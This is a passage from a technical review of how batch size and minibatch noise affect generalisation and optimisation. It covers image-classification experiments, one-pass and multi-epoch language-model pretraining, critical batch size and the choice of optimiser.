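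*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares batches of 64 and 512 at a constant temperature. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with momentum, weight decay and augmentation. They tuned the learning rate for the small batch to 0.05 and used the linear rule to set it to 0.4 for the large one.

On both datasets, the small batch had the highest training loss and the lowest test loss. On CIFAR-100, for example, training loss was 0.0022 with batches of 64 and 0.0015 with batches of 512, even though the small batch took eight times as many updates. Its lower test loss therefore did not come from fitting the training data better. A third method, which started with batches of 64 and enlarged them as the weights moved away from their starting point, took about 15% as many updates as the small batch and ended with a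 test loss between the other two.

This is cleaner evidence of regularisation than Johannsen's, but Fazla and colleagues did not tune the large batch separately. They also report test loss, which can rise when a network becomes more confident in its wrong answers, even if its accuracy stays the same. A lower test loss with a higher training loss may therefore partly reflect less extreme confidence.

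On ImageNet the advantage disappeared. Over 90 epochs, batches of 1,024 gave a test loss of 0.914 and batches of 128 gave 0.926, and the test losses fell in nearly the same order as the training losses. Fazla and colleagues attribute the disappearance to the size of the dataset, which has over a million images. The gap between training and test loss stayed small, so there was little overfitting for noise to prevent.

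## Experiments on one-pass training and language models

In one-pass training, the usual way to pretrain large language models, each minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. Gradients on repeated examples are biased because the parameters have already adapted to those examples. For instance, a memorised example produces almost no gradient, although a new example from the same source could produce a large one.

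One-pass training has no fixed training set to overfit, but the optimiser can still affect which solution a run reaches, because a neural network's loss has many low regions. In the multi-epoch experiments, the clearest sign of regularisation was a run that fit its training data worse but did better on new data. This cannot happen in one-pass training. Noise could still help if noisier runs reached a lower population loss than less noisy runs can, or if they reached the same loss with another useful property, such as lower sharpness.

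### Equal updates or equal data

A comparison of batch sizes in one-pass training can hold either the number of updates or the amount of data fixed, and the two can give opposite answers without any regularisation. In McCandlish and colleagues' formula, an update with batch size b makes 1/(1 + B/b) of the progress of a noiseless one, where B is their noise scale. The updates needed to reach a given loss are then proportional to 1 + B/b, and the examples needed are proportional to b + B. For B = 100:

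| Batch size | Updates, relative to noiseless training | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Large batches do better than small ones after the same number of updates, but worse after the same amount of data. Small batches may therefore do better at equal data only because they allow more updates. A small-batch advantage at equal updates would be much better evidence that noise itself helps, because the small-batch run would have done better with less data.

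### Paired runs with and without repetition

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) made the comparison at an equal number of updates. They trained each of three networks both in one pass and on repeated data, at several batch sizes, and averaged at least four runs per setting. CIFAR-5m is a set of five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | One-pass runs | Repeated-data runs | Optimiser |
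|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-5m | up to 5 million images | 50,000 images | SGD, momentum 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 10 epochs with random augmentation | 128,000 images | AdamW |
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), C4 | fresh text | about 100 million tokens | Adam, no weight decay |

In the one-pass runs, larger batches gave a lower test loss after the same number of updates on all three tasks. In the repeated-data runs, larger batches also did better at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small batches reached. The repeated-data curves followed the one-pass curves for most of training, so the small-batch advantage appeared only late. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the ResNet-18 results against the number of examples instead of updates, larger batches did worse in both settings, as the formula predicts.

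The ImageNet runs only approximate one-pass training, since the network was trained on ten altered copies of every image. The repeated-data runs also mix the effects of noise and repetition. GPT-2 was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 100 million tokens make about 760 batches of 64 sequences but only 95 batches of 512. After 4,800 updates, the small-batch run would have gone through the text about six times and the large-batch run about fifty times. Vyas and colleagues compare the lowest loss each run had reached, which keeps late overfitting out of the comparison. Even so, the large-batch run gets far fewer updates before it has repeated the text many times. The one-pass half of the experiment does not have this problem.

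### The golden path

Larger batches could do better than smaller ones after the same number of updates for two reasons. Runs with little noise might reach a better region that noisy runs cannot enter, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Or all runs might follow roughly the same route, with noise only slowing them down and scattering them around it. This second possibility is their golden path hypothesis, which holds that SGD in natural one-pass settings takes noisy steps along the path of noiseless gradient descent.

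They prove a simple version for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise of constant variance. In this case, the average path of SGD is exactly the path of gradient descent, and more noise raises the expected loss at every step. With curvature 1 and learning rate 0.1, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9 and adds fresh noise. If the noise stops, the variance it caused shrinks by 19% per step, and about 90% of it is gone after eleven steps. The theorem doesn't cover the mechanisms by which noise might regularise, because they depend on noise that varies with the parameters or on curvature that varies between minibatches. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave like the quadratic.

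Vyas and colleagues tested it by changing the batch size during training. They trained GPT-2 on C4 with batches of 64 for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, and then switched to 512 at the same learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed a time-shifted copy of the curve from a run that had used 512 throughout. The small-batch phase had delayed training without changing its path. Switching from 512 to 64 after 960 updates raised the loss immediately, and it then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve. The result held for other switching times on C4, and experiments on CIFAR-5m and ImageNet gave similar results.

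Models with the same loss can make different predictions, so they also compared predictions using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' predicted probabilities). Before the switch, the distance between a small-batch model and a large-batch model with the same loss was larger than the distance between two large-batch models with different random seeds. Soon after the switch, it fell to about the seed-to-seed level. On CIFAR-5m this also held for runs that started from identical weights.

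The GPT-2 result also bears on the theory of Adam. Raising the batch size eightfold at a fixed learning rate lengthens Adam's average step by a factor of up to √8 for parameters whose gradients are mostly noise, which changes the relative speeds of different parameters. In separable linear classification, such changes lead to a different classifier. In these runs, the test detected no effect of thousands of small-batch updates on the model's predictions, though differences between seeds could hide a modest preference. Vyas and colleagues also did not look for a golden path in the weights, where sharpness could differ and affect later fine-tuning or quantisation. Cattaneo and Shigida's one-pass Llama 3 experiment concerns this possibility.

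Vyas and colleagues argue that the result is not trivial, because explicit regularisation still has an effect in one-pass training even though there is nothing to overfit. On CIFAR-5m, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss. Weight decay also changes the course of optimisation, so this does not show that the network needed regularising in the usual sense. It does show that changing the training method, without adding data, can lower the population loss in one pass. Minibatch noise could have lowered it too, but in these experiments it did not.

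### Language models with batches of one

Marek and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this, because small batches did best. They compared runs trained on the same amount of data. Runs of the 30-million-parameter model described earlier used 600 million tokens in sequences of 512, which makes about 1.2 million updates with one sequence per batch but only 286 with batches of 4,096. The researchers searched a dense grid of settings for SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a variant of Adam that stores less information. All four reached their lowest validation loss at the smallest batch size. As batches grew, the loss rose and differed more between optimisers.

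Adam needed the higher β2 from Marek and colleagues' half-life rule to do this. They also found that the best learning rate grew by a factor of only about 3 between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, where the square-root rule predicts 32. Training with small batches was less sensitive to all of Adam's settings, so it was easier to tune.

Plain SGD, without momentum, came close to Adam when batches had one sequence. The evidence at larger scale is mixed:

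- With 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, SGD with single sequences matched AdamW with batches of 512. Adam and Adafactor with single sequences beat it. However, AdamW ran at published default settings, while SGD and Adafactor each had four learning rates to choose from.
- With 124 million parameters and 2.5 billion tokens, every optimiser had a tuned learning rate. Adam and Adafactor with single sequences only matched AdamW at 512, and SGD was slightly worse.

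In the fairer comparison, well-tuned Adam therefore reaches the same loss at both batch sizes. This agrees with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues and by Shallue and colleagues, who argued that all batch sizes below some threshold should do equally well for the same number of training tokens.

Where small batches did win, the likely reason is faster optimisation, since no data was repeated and there was no generalisation gap to close. Marek and colleagues also explain their results through optimisation. With few updates, each step must be long, and a simple optimiser predicts the loss badly far from the current point. They illustrate this with a loss that is ten times as steep in one direction as in another. Ten large-batch steps overshoot in the steep direction, and momentum damps the oscillation. A hundred small noisy steps do not overshoot and gain nothing from momentum. This matches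 Kunstner and colleagues' finding that Adam and sign descent gain more than SGD from large batches.

Batches of one or two sequences also cut hardware utilisation by roughly 30% to 70%. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that fully uses the hardware. That can be a few thousand tokens on one device and many millions on a large cluster.

### Critical batch size

The critical batch size is the threshold below which batch size hardly matters for a given amount of training data. Above it, increasing the batch no longer reduces the number of updates enough to justify the extra examples per update. This limits useful parallelism, because doubling both the number of machines and the batch size halves training time only while the batch stays below the threshold.

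A run above the critical batch size ends with a worse validation loss than a small-batch run on the same data. The cause may be too few updates or less regularisation, and training the large-batch run for more updates can distinguish them. If it was only short of updates, it catches up, as SGD partly did in Srećković and colleagues' language models. Smith and colleagues' image networks did worse on new data with the largest batches, even with equal updates and a lower training loss. Only the pattern in the image networks indicates regularisation, and Vyas and colleagues did not find it in one-pass training.

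B_simple is a common estimate of the critical batch size, but it relies on assumptions about the optimiser and the curvature that may not hold in deep learning. Merrill and colleagues measured the threshold directly for language models, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes. They started several continuations from one checkpoint, multiplied the batch size by k and Adam's learning rate by √k, and trained each for the same number of tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss matched that of a small-batch continuation within a set tolerance. It started small, grew rapidly and then levelled off. Because they set the learning rate by the square-root rule, a larger batch might have met the tolerance with a better learning rate.

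Fazla and colleagues offer a reason for the growth. They measured the gradient variance of OLMo2 models with 100 million to one billion parameters at random points around the starting weights. The variance grew with distance from the start, roughly as the distance to the power 0.98 in the smallest model and 1.49 in the largest. These were random displacements of untrained models, so they are weak evidence of how the variance changes during training. In pretraining on C4, however, a scheduler that enlarged the batch as the weights moved away from the start reached a lower validation loss than either a fixed small or a fixed large batch on the same number of tokens. It used less than 10% of the small batch's updates. The small batch had the lowest test loss in the image experiments with repeated data, but here it did worse than the scheduler, which reduced noise late in training. This is the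 opposite of what we would expect if persistent noise helped.

In their analysis, momentum of 0.9 reduces the required batch size by the factor of 19 derived earlier, but training then takes 19 times as many updates.

Below the threshold, very different amounts of noise can give nearly the same loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on a budget of 10.4 billion tokens, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each. Across this range, the gradient variance changed eightfold and the number of updates fell from about 40,000 to 5,000. The best loss stayed within 0.001 up to a million tokens and within 0.004 at two million. If noise regularised the model noticeably, the loss should have worsened steadily as batches grew.

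### Muon and other optimisers at large batch sizes

The choice of optimiser affects how well training works with large batches. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP, which combines Adam with a rotation of the gradient matrices, was best from 128,000 to a million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012 in validation loss. At two million tokens it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo, an older optimiser that also works on whole weight matrices. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at two million. These differences are small, but the reversals also appeared with a different method of controlling the size of the weights.

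They also tested 216 rules for carrying Muon's settings from one batch size to another. For language models, the best rule kept Muon's learning rate fixed and increased weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For one-pass image classification on CIFAR-5m, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked better. For language models at a million tokens or more, two rules they derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged.

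A model with a quadratic loss suggests why no single rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size works. In each direction, the best learning rate for sign descent with momentum grows as the square root of the batch size when noise is large relative to curvature, and almost in proportion to the batch size when curvature dominates, so different directions need different adjustments. The same model explains how the ranking of optimisers can reverse as the batch size changes. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which speeds up progress in flat directions but also amplifies the noise there. Dang and colleagues prove that SGD can do better with small batches and Newton's method with large ones, even if both use their best learning rate and momentum.

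To test this on a real model, they took a Muon run partway through training and raised the batch from 128,000 to two million tokens. Its loss was then higher than that of a run that kept the small batch. They next used small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions and large-batch updates in the rest. Over the next 8% of training, this closed 35% to 59.5% of the gap, while using small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. Much of the short-term damage from a large batch thus came from a few steep directions where one long step does worse than many short ones. This is a failure of optimisation, and explaining it doesn't require flat minima or missing regularisation.

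Larger training runs suggest the same conclusion, but with weaker controls. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. With a batch twice the size of the AdamW baseline's, reached gradually early in training, Muon clearly beat AdamW on final training loss and later benchmarks. The large-batch recipe for both optimisers included this gradual increase, so comparisons with the baseline batch size change the schedule as well as the noise.

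### When the text runs out

Language models are again being trained on repeated data because computing power grows faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%. Repetition makes overfitting possible again, but Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. Both *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) and *q0* (2026) start from this result. With so few passes, the conclusions from one-pass training probably still hold approximately.

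With more passes, validation loss eventually rises while training loss keeps falling. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found the lowest validation loss after about 9 to 14 passes over 10 to 100 million tokens, and earlier for larger models. This is consistent with the figure of four passes, because the benefit of each additional pass starts to shrink long before another pass raises validation loss.

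Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens and found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 was far too weak. The best value rose from 0.8 for the smallest model, trained for 16 passes, to 3.2 for the largest, trained for 8 passes. At a weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model, but with tuned weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew. The extrapolated loss for an infinitely large model was 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result without the stronger weight decay. Explicit regularisation therefore made a large difference in the setting where minibatch noise might also have helped.

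They also report that smaller batches did better, and cite Keskar's and Smith's work on small-batch generalisation in support. But their test used one pass, a weight decay of 0.1 and a fixed learning rate. A single pass over 200 million tokens takes fewer than 800 updates with batches of 64 sequences and about 100 with batches of 512. The large-batch runs had too few updates, and because the data wasn't repeated, there was little for noise to regularise. This result fits with Marek and colleagues' findings on optimisation speed rather than with the multi-epoch image experiments.

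The same caution applies to their test of continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on text about one subject. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on four billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Batch size | Passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens | 512 | 1 | 30.6% |
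| 4 billion tokens | 64 | 1 | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens | 64 | 4 | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, eight models averaged | 64 | 4 | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens | 512 | 1 | 39.2% |

Reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 gained 3.9 points, more than the three extra passes did. But both batch sizes used the same learning rate, so the small-batch run took eight times as many steps of similar length. A higher learning rate might have given the large batch part of that gain.

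Fine-tuning also usually repeats its data, and it often uses small batches to save memory. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for five passes over a set of mathematics problems. They reduced the batch size from 16 to 1 and raised β2 from 0.95 to 0.997 to keep the half-life constant. The smaller batch removed the need to store accumulated gradients and, with Adafactor, brought the memory for training all the weights close to that of LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

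The largest gains in data-limited pretraining came from averaging several models. Kim and colleagues' best 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, and an average of eight such models reached 3.32. Varying only the order of the training data between the models gave most of this gain, and more than varying only their starting weights. Part of each model's error therefore depended on the order in which it read the text, and averaging reduced that part. Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model trained on the same minibatches in every pass. In their theory, the error that varies between models is the part that keeps growing late in training, and averaging E models divides it by E, which allows longer training. In their language-model experiments, four averaged models had a validation loss 0.16 lower than a single model of twice the width, using the same amount of computation.
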